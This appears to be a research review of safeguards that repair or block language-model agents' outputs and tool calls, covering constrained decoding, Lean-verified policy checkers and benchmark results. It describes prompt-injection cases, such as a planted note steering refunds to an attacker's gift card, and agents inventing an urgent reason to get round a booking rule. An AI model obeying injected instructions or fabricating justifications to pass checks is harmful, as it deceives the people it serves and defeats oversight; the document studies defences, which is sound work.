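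Bielova and Massacci (2012) later offered a partial remedy for behaviour that consists of repeated rounds, such as one purchase after another. Their monitor removes only the bad rounds. Taleb and colleagues describe more general approaches that limit how a monitor may alter a bad sequence, rank sequences independently of the policy, or assign a penalty to each edit and minimise the total. They consider fixed penalties too rigid because the value of an edit depends on its context.

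Their own system generates every modification the monitor is allowed to make, discards those that break the policy, and ranks the rest by an ordering the user supplies. Suppose a policy requires a program to eventually close every file it opens, and a program has closed several files but left the last one open. Deleting the entire run would satisfy the policy. If the ordering ranks runs higher when they open and then close more files, the monitor will close the last file instead.

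These replies answer the formal complaint, since a ranking separates a small fix from a wholesale deletion. But someone still has to choose a good ranking, and a poor one makes a monitor no less sound or transparent. The "no surprises" property proposed in *Predictability of Enforcement* depends on a similar choice, because someone must first define what counts as a small change in the input or output.

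### Ordered options, similar texts and ranked lists

The choice of distance matters much less when the options can be ranked in a single order. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) studied a language model that decides how carefully a company should check a new employee. The options, from least to most cautious, are a standard check, an enhanced check and approval by a human. A fixed rule sets the minimum level of caution for each employee. For example, a contractor or manager with high data access needs human approval. The system then runs the model's proposal or the minimum, whichever is more cautious.

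Raising a proposal that is too low to the minimum is a minimal repair. The admissible set contains the minimum and everything above it, so the minimum is the nearest admissible option. This is true for any distance that grows with each step up the ladder, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether the top step is bigger than the bottom one.

Pacella and colleagues tested the system on 166 synthetic employee profiles, 43 of which required human approval. Without the repair, the model Qwen2.5 chose the enhanced check for all 43, which was one step too low. It was still 74% accurate on whether a case needed human approval, because most cases didn't. With the repair, the system sent all 43 to a human. In one typical run, it also raised 100 other decisions from standard to enhanced.

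The perfect score follows from the design, since the company's policy supplied both the minimum and the correct answers. A rule-based program with no language model also scored perfectly, so the study does not show that starting from the model's proposal gained anything. The repair also corrects only unsafe decisions. Overly cautious ones are admissible, so transparency requires the safeguard to leave them alone. Another model, Llama 3.1, unnecessarily sent 10 employees to human approval without the repair and still sent 8 with it.

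Free text, such as an email the agent wants to send, has no ordered levels to compare or fields to count. A designer can instead use a neural network to convert each version of the text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and treat versions as close if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. This measure captures similarity in topic and wording better than similarity in effect. "I accept the offer" and "I do not accept the offer" have the same subject and share most of their words, so their embeddings may well be close. The same is true of two payment instructions that differ by one digit in the account number. Embeddings seem safest for choosing among versions that already agree on every detail that matters.

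A designer can also rank the alternatives by preference instead of measuring distance. For payments, the order might be to pay the full amount later, then to pay a reduced amount today, then to pay nothing. The safeguard runs the first option that the checker accepts. A guardrail for a language-model agent can rank its candidate edits in the same way. A ranked list is easy to read and has no units to get wrong, but it doesn't account for the size of each change. The payment list would delay a payment of 501 euros by two days, even if reducing it by one euro would allow it to go through today.

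Sometimes the request itself needs repair. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, consider an agent looking for an apartment when none meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time. The agent should then propose the smallest permitted change to the limits, together with an apartment that fits the changed limits. To do this, it has to compare a higher rent with a longer commute, which raises the same problem as comparing euros with days. This kind of repair suits a user's preferences but not an agent's own safety rules, because relaxing those rules would defeat their purpose.

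### The nearest probability distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A safeguard can therefore repair the whole distribution instead of a single output, by replacing the model's distribution *p* with a distribution *q* that gives forbidden outputs zero probability.

The usual measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

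KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

The sum runs over all outputs *x* with *q*(*x*) > 0. The divergence is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. This follows from the inequality log *t* ≤ *t* − 1, which is an equality only at *t* = 1. Applying it gives −KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q* log(*p*/*q*) ≤ Σ (*p* − *q*) ≤ 0, and both inequalities are equalities only if *p* = *q*.

Let *S* be the set of permitted outputs and *Z* the total probability that the model gives to *S*, which must be above zero. *Conditioning* the model on *S* means removing the forbidden outputs and dividing the remaining probabilities by *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again. Call the result *p*ₛ. For any permitted output, *p*(*x*) = *Z* *p*ₛ(*x*). Substituting this into the divergence, for any *q* that gives probability only to permitted outputs, gives

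KL(*q*‖*p*) = KL(*q*‖*p*ₛ) − log *Z*

The last term does not depend on *q*, and KL(*q*‖*p*ₛ) reaches its minimum of zero only when *q* = *p*ₛ. So the closest permitted distribution is the original one conditioned on the output being permitted. Its drift is −log *Z*, which depends only on how much probability the model gave to permitted outputs. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) uses this result to justify keeping relative probabilities unchanged when it retains only some of the possible readings of a scanned text. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to define the ideal model that always obeys a constraint.

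Here too the result depends on the measure of distance. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three outputs and the first is forbidden. Conditioning gives the other two 0.75 and 0.25, so the likelier one remains three times as likely. Minimizing the straight-line distance between the probabilities would instead add 0.3 to each, giving 0.6 and 0.4. The order of the arguments in KL divergence also matters. If the model gives any probability to a forbidden output, KL(*p*‖*q*) is infinite for every permitted *q*, so it can't rank the candidates.

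A system can condition the model's distribution on permitted outputs by drawing independently from the model until it gets a permitted one. The output it keeps follows *p*ₛ exactly, so blocking and retrying is a minimal repair of the distribution, even though it edits no individual output. Retrying takes 1/*Z* attempts on average, which is impractical if permitted outputs are rare.

### Masking one token at a time

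To avoid the retries, most systems enforce the rules while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. Before each one, the system rules out every token that would make a permitted output impossible and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This method, called *masking*, guarantees a permitted output in one pass but does not give the conditioned distribution.

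Suppose the model starts with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. After A, only 1% of the model's probability goes to permitted endings, while after B every ending is permitted. The permitted outputs starting with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those starting with B have 0.1. Conditioning gives A a probability of 0.009/0.109, or about 8%. Masking allows both tokens, since each can still lead to a permitted ending, so it picks A 90% of the time and then forces one of the unlikely permitted endings.

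For an agent, A might start a call to a payment tool and B might start a question to the user. If 99% of the model's probability after A is on forbidden recipients, masking makes the agent pay a permitted recipient that the model rarely chose, while conditioning makes it ask the user 92% of the time.

Masking is also a minimal repair, but one made separately at every token. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives this by applying the proof above to the next token alone. The drift at each step is −log *Z*ₜ, where *Z*ₜ is the probability the model gives to the tokens still allowed, and the drift of the whole text is the average sum of these terms. In the example, choosing the first token adds no drift because both tokens are allowed. Forcing the ending after A adds −log 0.01, about 4.6 with natural logarithms, and this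 happens 90% of the time, so masking has a total drift of about 4.1. Conditioning has a drift of −log 0.109, about 2.2, so taking the nearest option at every step gives a result almost twice as far away.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that permits only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that begin with 1, that share fell to 30%. Whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000, an answer it would almost never have given on its own.

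At each step, the exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish with a permitted output if it continued from that token without constraints. That chance is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which gives the 8% above. Masking in effect rounds every chance above zero up to 1. Computing the correction exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

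Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with the same rounding and refines it with each output it draws. It records how much probability the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates accordingly. In the example with A and B, a single draw that starts with A lowers the estimate for A to 0.01. Real grammars have far more branches to explore. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some the distribution barely improved. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the method inefficient in practice for this reason. An agent that has to make one tool call can't wait for thousands of samples.

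A newer method, described by Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *The Parser Already Knows*, is quick enough. They train a small model in advance to estimate the chance that a partial output will end in a permitted way. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record which are valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the position in the grammar, which the masking software already tracks. On average, the method's divergence from the conditioned distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. The outputs remain valid because the method only reweights tokens that the mask allows. The tests covered database queries and logical formulas. Rules about what an agent may do with its tools would need their own training samples, and position in a grammar may be much less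 useful for predicting whether an output will follow them.

A smaller divergence does not necessarily mean better answers, because conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities among permitted outputs, and these can favour wrong answers. On one of Park and colleagues' programming problems, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs out of 2,000 and masking produced only 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, masking produced 363 correct programs and ASAp 69, because masking's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. Overall, Park and colleagues found no strong effect on the number of problems solved.

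### Outcomes and task value

All these distances compare actions or their probabilities. But very different commands can have the same effect. For example, moving a file has the same result as copying it and deleting the original. A small change to a command can also make it delete a different file. A designer who cares about effects can use a model of the environment to predict each action's outcome, and measure the distance between the predicted outcomes.

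For many machines, the distance between outcomes is again a weighted distance between actions. If the outcome changes in proportion to the action, so that *a* leads to *f* + *ga*, the outcomes of *a* and *d* differ by *g*(*a* − *d*). The squared distance between these outcomes weights each part of the action by how strongly it affects the outcome. A one-degree change in steering should therefore count for much more at motorway speed than in a car park.

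The safeguard often rejects a proposal because of its outcome. Minimizing outcome distance then selects the permitted action with the most similar outcome, which for a collision is a near miss. The designer therefore has to exclude from the comparison the parts of the outcome that made the proposal unacceptable.

Another option is to measure how much the repair worsens performance on the task. In reinforcement learning, a function *Q*(*s*, *a*) can give the total future penalty for taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) compares two ways of using it. A system can project the action with the lowest *Q* onto the safe actions by straight-line distance, or it can choose the safe action with the lowest *Q*.

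Directly searching for the safe action with the lowest *Q* provably gives the best safe behaviour, provided *Q* is correct for all safe actions. A better safe policy would have to choose, in some situation, a safe action with a lower *Q* than the lowest one available. Projection gives the same result when the proposal is already safe. When it isn't, the nearest safe action need not be the one with the lowest *Q*. Projection can also go wrong if the system has learned *Q* only from safe actions. Its values for unsafe actions may then be meaningless, and an error in *Q* may make an unsafe proposal look attractive.

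The two-supplier example shows how the loss arises. Suppose the harm from underpaying is the square of the shortfall for the larger supplier and three times the square for the smaller one. The straight-line repair (2, 0) leaves both suppliers 1 unit short, so the total harm is 1 + 3 = 4. The payment (1.5, 0.5) reduces it to 2.25 + 0.75 = 3. Giving the smaller supplier a weight of 3 produced this same repair earlier, because the squared distance with those weights equals the harm. More generally, if the harm is a smooth function and the proposal is the best action without the rules, a distance weighted by the curvature of that function closely approximates the loss for small repairs.

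In the simplest case, the action is a single number, the permitted values form one range, and the result only gets worse as the number moves away from the proposal. The permitted value nearest in straight-line distance is then also the best one. This holds for the prepaid phone top-up but not for the train ticket, because paying only part of the fare buys nothing.

Gros and colleagues illustrate the loss from projection with a sketch but do not measure it, saying only that its size depends on the problem. Their alternative needs a reliable *Q*, which is hard to obtain for most tasks people give to language-model agents. It also ignores the proposal, since the action it picks depends only on the situation. Little is lost if the proposal came from the same *Q*. But when a human operator is steering, or an agent has read a long set of instructions, the proposal may be the best available evidence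 of what the person wants, and staying close to it preserves some of that information.

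## Repairing tool calls made by language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls. Each call names a tool and gives values for its arguments. A call to a refund tool, for example, might give an order number and the account that should receive the money. Changing these values is not always enough to make a call permitted. A refund of the right amount to the right account can still break a rule if the agent has not checked who the customer is.

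The rules for these tool calls usually concern the present state (the shop must have delivered an order before the customer can return it), earlier steps (the agent must have looked up the order first) and consent (the customer must have confirmed this particular return). Changing the account in a call can satisfy a rule about which account to use, but it can't supply a customer's missing confirmation.

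Designers have tried three responses when a safeguard rejects a tool call. The safeguard can rewrite the call, which is the minimal repair described in earlier sections. It can explain the rejection to the model and let it write another call. Or it can leave the call unchanged and obtain whatever is missing, such as the customer's approval.

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, an early example of rewriting, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 and Codex write plans for chores in VirtualHome, a simulated home that accepts only a fixed set of actions. The plans made about as much sense as human ones, but the simulator could rarely run them. So the researchers gave the model an existing plan as an example and replaced each step the model wrote with the permitted action closest in meaning.

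*PlaSma* (2023), which later compared a smaller planner with Huang and colleagues' planner, distinguishes whether the environment can carry out a step (executability) from whether the plan's steps accomplish the task (correctness). Replacing steps with the nearest available actions made plans far more executable, but when people judged the results, Huang and colleagues found a trade-off with correctness. This trade-off is to be expected, because the nearest available action may not do what the original step intended. For example, if a plan includes wiping the table and the simulator has no wiping action, the closest match might be touching the table, which runs without error but doesn't clean it.

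### How LEANGUARD decides whether a call may run

LEANGUARD, the system from the budget example at the start of this report, is the most fully documented attempt to rewrite tool calls. Sankar and colleagues write its policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about its programs.

A policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit authorizes a class of calls, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid excludes calls outright. The decision is

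allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (every rule evaluates without error)

where only the rules that apply to the call count. The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a forbid excludes payments to accounts on a fraud list, and the list fails to load. A careless checker could conclude that the account is not on the list and let the payment through. LEANGUARD denies the call.

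The checker takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, never from the agent's statements or text inside a tool's output. In one illustration, a customer exchanges an item, and a planted note contains an instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card and a claim that the customer has agreed. LEANGUARD denies the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the log contains no confirmation. Each confirmation is valid only once, for a call with exactly the details the customer saw. The system also logs each admitted call before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is still unknown.

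Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision agrees with the logical meaning of the policy for every possible history. The proof assumes that the database facts are accurate and that every consequential call goes through the checker.

They tested the system on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. Their policies had 45 rules for 43 tools. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no guard, a guard that said only that the call had not run, and a guard that explained each denial. The unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The guarded agents executed none, as the design guarantees.

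Task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with unexplained denials and 70.9% with explanations. The loss came from the shop tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations, while the other two domains improved slightly.

The formal rules cover only part of the benchmark's written policy, so Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the runs against the full text. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded runs, 5.6% of those with bare denials and 6.5% of those with explanations. LEANGUARD had admitted every call in the flagged guarded runs. With explanations, the judge objected to 97 calls:

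- 38 concerned consent that the log recorded but that the judge, reading only the conversation, did not accept.
- 22 depended on facts the judge could not see, such as a record that the customer was abroad.
- 34 concerned behaviour that no formal rule covered, such as transferring the customer to a human.
- 3 only read data.

The consent cases may not all be mistakes by the judge, because another language model simulated the confirmation screen and an audit found some faulty confirmations, including one that left out the customer's payment limit. The judge was also the largest of the five models under test, so it graded some of its own runs. This makes the flagged share a rough measure, and the difference between the two guarded conditions could easily be due to chance.

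On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of instructions hidden in data it read from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had read-only permission, so their success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone-company tasks are a fairer test because few of them require changing anything. On those tasks, the success rate stayed at 75% for legitimate requests and fell from 55.1% to 2.4% for direct attacks.

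In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD had allowed no tool call that changed anything, and in 158 it had allowed no call at all. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a wrong bill amount, a false reason for requesting card details or a manipulated diagnosis. A safeguard that checks only tool calls can't repair these replies. In the customer-service and travel attacks that the benchmark scores on the reply alone, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

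### What a rejected call needs

After the τ²-bench runs, Sankar and colleagues replayed the log of every guarded run and sorted the 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Denials | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different argument values | 252 | 15.6% |
| A tool from its own interface | 534 | 33.1% |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | 18.5% |
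| The customer's approval | 185 | 11.5% |
| No call, because the action was already done | 191 | 11.8% |
| No call, because the policy rules the action out | 153 | 9.5% |

A safeguard that can only change arguments cannot help in five cases out of six. Missing steps and missing approvals account for 483 denials, almost twice as many as wrong arguments. The largest group came from phone-company agents trying to operate the customer's own device, for which they had no tool. In another 344 cases, the right response was to do nothing, so a safeguard should not have looked for a nearby permitted call.

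These shares come from small models and three particular policies. A payments agent with strict spending limits would probably produce many more denials that changing the arguments could fix.

### Rewriting the call

For the 252 denials caused by argument values, LEANGUARD searches for a replacement. Write *x* for the proposed arguments, *C* for a finite list of candidate edits and *D*(*x*′) for the decision on the same call with arguments *x*′. The search looks for an *x*′ in *C* such that

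EditOK(*x*, *x*′) ∧ *D*(*x*′) = allow

The condition *EditOK* specifies which edits preserve the user's intent. In the budget example, it requires that the task allow a smaller amount.

The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one for which it can prove both parts. It uses a ranked list, like those in the previous section, rather than a numerical distance. Lean's proof checker verifies the proof without using the language model. The proof applies only to the situation in which the search found it, so a repaired call would have to pass the ordinary check again before running. If the search finds nothing, a suitable edit may still exist outside the list.

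The proof shows that the policy allows the new call. It can only show that the edit meets the written condition for intent, and that condition may not match what the customer wants.

The search repaired 88 denials, taking a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70. It fixed 34.9% of the 252 denials that new arguments could fix, which measures how well the search does its job. An operator who switched it on would notice something closer to 5.5%, the share of all 1,613 denials that it repaired.

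Even the first figure depends heavily on one rule, because 64 of the 88 repairs sent a refund to the order's original payment method. Another 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The search repaired 64 of the 65 denied returns, but only 24 of the other 187 fixable denials, or 13%. It had no candidates to try for 47 of the 252 fixable denials. It repaired none of the 38 denied flight bookings and only 4 of the 58 denied payment requests in the phone-company domain. In one of those 4, the agent had requested payment of a bill that was not yet overdue, and the search substituted the customer's overdue bill.

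Tool calls that break the refund rule are unusually easy to repair. The rule, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quote from the benchmark's retail policy in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The original method is in the order record, so finding the repair takes little more than looking it up.

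The same rule shows why the intent condition is necessary. One test customer in that benchmark wants to return an order but insists on a refund to PayPal and threatens to complain about anything else. Changing one argument to send the refund to the original card would satisfy the policy, but the customer has refused that option.

Argument repair may also matter less as models improve. The two smallest models produced 179 of the 252 fixable denials. The largest produced 6, and the search repaired none of them.

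Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the runs had ended, so the agents never received these repairs. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later issued, on its own, the same call that the search proposed. The task succeeded in 16 of those 22 cases (73%) and in 7 of the other 66 (11%).

This is decent evidence that the search finds the corrections that successful agents make, but it does not show that supplying the repair would raise success from 11% to 73%. An agent that finds the right correction is probably also doing better on the rest of the task, or has an easier task. A run with several similar denials may count more than once. The proposed call was also not always necessary, since 7 tasks succeeded without it. To measure the benefit, someone would have to give the repairs to a randomly chosen half of the runs and compare the success rates of the two halves.

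### Explaining the denial

The simplest alternative is to return the call to the model with an explanation. LEANGUARD's message lists the rules the call broke and adds a hint in plain language, for example to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

Explaining denials had a modest effect compared with bare denials. Agents repeated the rejected call and met the same denial 22% of the time instead of 30%, and the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and got the action through for 48 of 526 rejected actions (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) after bare denials. More than nine in ten rejected actions still never ran, though for some of them that was the right outcome. About three quarters of the recovered actions belonged to solved tasks in both conditions, so explanations increased the number of recoveries but not the proportion that were useful.

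Overall task success was 2 percentage points higher when denials came with explanations, but the difference could be due to chance. Four of the five models improved, by 2.2 to 5.8 points. The largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, but the explanations are unlikely to have caused the drop. It solved 43 tasks only in the run with bare denials, and in 35 of them it received no denials in the run with explanations, so it saw no explanations.

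A more detailed message that shows where a value must come from can help much more. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) represent everything an agent reads and writes as rows in database tables, and treat each tool call as a new row that must pass a check. Their rules can restrict both an argument's value and its source. Suppose a user asks an agent to rebuy a shirt, and an advertisement in an email tells it to buy diet pills too. The two purchase calls look equally harmless, but the checker allows the shirt because its product number comes from the user's order history, and rejects the pills because their product number comes from the email.

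After a rejection, the agent receives the failed condition, a message written for that rule and a list of the tables it may use. It must then write a database query that fetches the argument from those tables instead of typing the value itself. The checker tests both the result and where it came from.

Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a violation on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks with planted attacks, using a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters:

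| After a violation | Change in task success (points) |
| --- | --- |
| End the run | −36.2 |
| Report only that the agent violated a security policy | −10.5 |
| Give the specific explanation | +6.5 |

Attacks almost never succeeded in any of the three conditions, so how detailed the message was affected only the agent's usefulness. With specific explanations, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. Each of the nine other defences compared had either low task success or many successful attacks.

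The rules, however, were specific to each task. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, drafted them from the user's request, following examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. In the shirt example, the agent receives a message after a violation with the instruction to buy the shirt from the order history, which nearly restates the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reminding a distracted agent of the user's request. A company-wide policy, written before anyone knows the request, could not provide that reminder.

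Generated rules can also be too strict. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the guard raised average success across five models by 12.7 points, but one model that had been nearly perfect without the guard did worse with it because the rules excluded some safe actions.

**Suggesting a call.** In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tell the agent which call to make. Their system translates a company's written manual into two sets of formal conditions, one on the order of calls and one on their arguments. It uses the ordering conditions to build a map of the possible situations. For each situation, the map marks the tools that would make a violation unavoidable and the tools that would bring the task closer to completion.

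When MENTOR blocks a call because a step is missing, it suggests that step. When the arguments are wrong, a solver looks for values that satisfy the rules. For example, an agent tries to book business class from Toronto to Chicago, but the manual allows business class only for an urgent reason. The solver keeps the route and excludes business class, and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. This is close to minimal repair, except that the agent still has to issue the call and may decline to. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step remains undone, up to a limit on the number of calls.

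An error message that explains a rule can also show an agent how to get round it. In the business-class case, the booking tool's own error message includes the exception for urgent need, and unguarded agents often responded by inventing one. MENTOR's suggestion omits the exception, and the system accepts an urgent reason only if the user gave one. AgentSpec, the rule-based guard, blocked business class in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and 5 of the runs ended with no flight booked. In a different task, a guard that relies on a language-model judge misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups.

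Anand and colleagues count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. By this measure, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, rising from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. Small open models gained the most. Llama 3.1, for example, rose from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks.

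On some other tasks, Llama 3.1 kept repeating blocked calls despite the suggestions. A second version of the system helped more on those tasks. It masks forbidden tool names as the model writes and makes useful ones more likely.

Errors in translating the manual carry over into the formal conditions. When a weaker model translated the manual for one set of tasks, the share of those tasks that a Qwen3 agent solved in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%.

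Anand and colleagues also found that one benchmark did not check tool-call arguments. In its patient-registration tasks, 68% of the unguarded Qwen3 agent's runs that were counted as successful had registered a patient with details that did not match what the agent had just looked up. No successful run with MENTOR's written suggestions had this problem, because a rule blocked such calls.

**Having the model write the call again.** Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues, relies less on messages. It checks each call as soon as the model finishes writing it. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it and has the model continue from the point where it chose the tool, with a penalty on the text that led to the violation. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for them Agent-C resends the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failures, it stops retrying,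 blocks the call and records an error, which the model receives on its next turn.

A solver checks whether the calls so far, together with the new one, could still be part of a run that satisfies the whole policy. A rule that the agent must close every file it opens therefore does not prevent it from opening a file, because it can close the file later.

In every test, Agent-C's runs complied fully with the formal policy. On retail tasks, the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 25.5% to 53.3% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 76.5% to 80.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 71.0% to 73.6% with GPT-5. Part of this gain comes from the measure, which gives no credit for a task completed by breaking a rule. The unguarded Qwen3 model broke a rule in 62% of its retail runs, so it could not have scored above 38%. In 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer, unguarded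 Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time, but with Agent-C it never did.

Rewriting part of a call also worked better than starting over. With the smallest Qwen3 model, the success rate on retail tasks was 42.1% when the system could delete part of the call and continue from there, and 36.5% when it had to resend the prompt. The model also produced 40% less text when the system could delete and continue.

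These tests also include the customer who wanted a PayPal refund. Without a guard, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal, which its instructions prohibited. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human. LEANGUARD's search would probably have redirected the refund, which would have completed the return without settling the dispute. Agent-C does not require the next call to resemble the rejected one, so the model could choose a different kind of action.

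### Obtaining what is missing

When a call lacks only an approval or a fact, the proposed action may be exactly right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, therefore leave the call's arguments unchanged and minimize the list of things to obtain before it can run. They call this "minimal repair", a term the rest of this report uses differently. Their repair has zero drift and changes the set of permitted actions instead.

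Their system keeps a graph of what the user has authorized, what the agent has verified and what follows from both. Suppose a user books flights for passengers A and B with a limit of $100 each, then changes B's travel date, and the new fare is $120. The system cancels only the parts of the authorization that depended on B's old date, so the authorization for A's flight still stands. It shows the user that the new fare is $120, $20 over the limit, and asks for a higher limit for B. If the user agrees, the system checks the same booking again and runs it, provided none of the facts behind the decision has changed.

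The system blocks the call if it breaks a business rule that the user cannot waive. If nothing is missing, it authorizes the call. Otherwise, it works out what to request.

Let *M* be the set of missing items. Some of them follow automatically from others. If the agent has no fare quote, for instance, it also lacks the total price, but obtaining the quote supplies both. The system requests only

*F* = {*m* ∈ *M* : no other item in *M* would automatically supply *m*}

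Every missing item is in *F* or follows from something in *F*, because the graph has no loops and tracing an item back must reach a starting point. A smaller request would not be enough, since by definition nothing else in *M* can supply the members of *F*. Requesting *F* minimizes what the system requests at one check, but not the length of the conversation, because an answer may reveal that something else is missing.

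Users need to approve new consequences separately. For example, paying a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate forfeits $152, which a user who approved the payment may not have noticed. The system therefore requires the user to confirm the loss as a separate item.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed without any unauthorized or rule-breaking change, which is close to what this report calls the safe success rate.

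| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, with the graph | Retail, no guard | Retail, with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 80% | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 50% | 64% | 59.6% | 69.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50% | 72% | 78.1% | 82.5% |

The number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 across the six combinations. Two language-model reviewers judged safety, and a person settled their disagreements.

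Much of the airline gain came from obtaining missing items. A version that only checked calls safely completed 64%, 60% and 66% of the tasks with the three models. Adding requests for missing items raised these rates to 72%, 64% and 70%. The full system, which also remembers approvals from one action to the next, reached 80%, 64% and 72%. Each task was run only once and counts for 2 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

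A separate test measured the value of short requests by changing permissions and facts before a recorded action and limiting how many requests the system could make. With four requests allowed, the graph completed 91.7% of cases safely, compared with 69.4% for a version that requested every missing item. However, the answers were scripted, and a real customer may misunderstand a request or approve it without reading it. The τ²-bench customers were also simulated.

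The method also depends on developers to list the consequences that need approval. When Wang and colleagues removed the separate approval of consequences but still required approval of the exact call, the number of unsafe airline tasks rose from 0 to 2, from 4 to 9 and from 2 to 7 for the three models. A consequence that developers failed to list would also go without separate approval.

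## Why a permitted action can still do harm

A safeguard can guarantee only that the action it runs satisfies the written rules. That action may still do immediate damage. The rules may be wrong or incomplete, the action may be too close to a limit or no longer serve the purpose of the original proposal, or an attacker may have shaped that proposal.

### Gaps and mistakes in the rules

Suppose an agent at a clinic proposes to send an outside researcher a table of patients' names, diagnoses and medicines. The policy forbids sending diagnoses outside the clinic, so the safeguard deletes the diagnosis column, which is the smallest edit that satisfies the rule. The researcher still receives each patient's name and medicines, and a prescription for insulin reveals diabetes almost as clearly as the diagnosis would.

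Minimal repair keeps as much of a proposed action as the rules allow. If the rules cover only part of what made the proposal harmful, the repaired action tends to keep the rest, whereas blocking the proposal would have let none of it through.

A wrong number in a rule has a similar effect. Suppose a company wants its agent to pay at most 400 units without approval, but the formal rule mistakenly sets the limit at 4,000. Whether the safeguard blocks or repairs rejected proposals, the agent can overpay by proposing an amount between 400 and 4,000. A safeguard that repairs them also turns every proposal above 4,000 into a payment of 4,000, the largest overpayment the mistaken rule allows.

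Such mistakes are likely because companies write their policies in ordinary language, which then has to be translated into formal rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises existing systems for typically leaving the translation to a language model without validating the result.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and reported that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language were semantically correct. It warns that a wrong specification gives false assurance, since a verifier may find no violation in an unsafe plan.

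Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which models translated descriptions of simple tasks into PDDL, a language that gives planning software a starting situation and a goal. The lower number is GPT-4o's score without extra training. The higher, the best of any model tested, is the score of Gemma 2 27B, an open model trained on the benchmark's own examples. Zuo and colleagues marked each translation by converting it into a graph of objects and facts, adding any facts that the goal implied, and checking whether the result matched the graph of a correct version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were readable PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that planning software could solve, so about 70% were solvable but described the wrong problem.

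This is weak evidence about safety rules today. The models date from 2024, and the tasks were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. In many of the errors, the models labelled objects with types that the planning domain did not define, and scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those labels.

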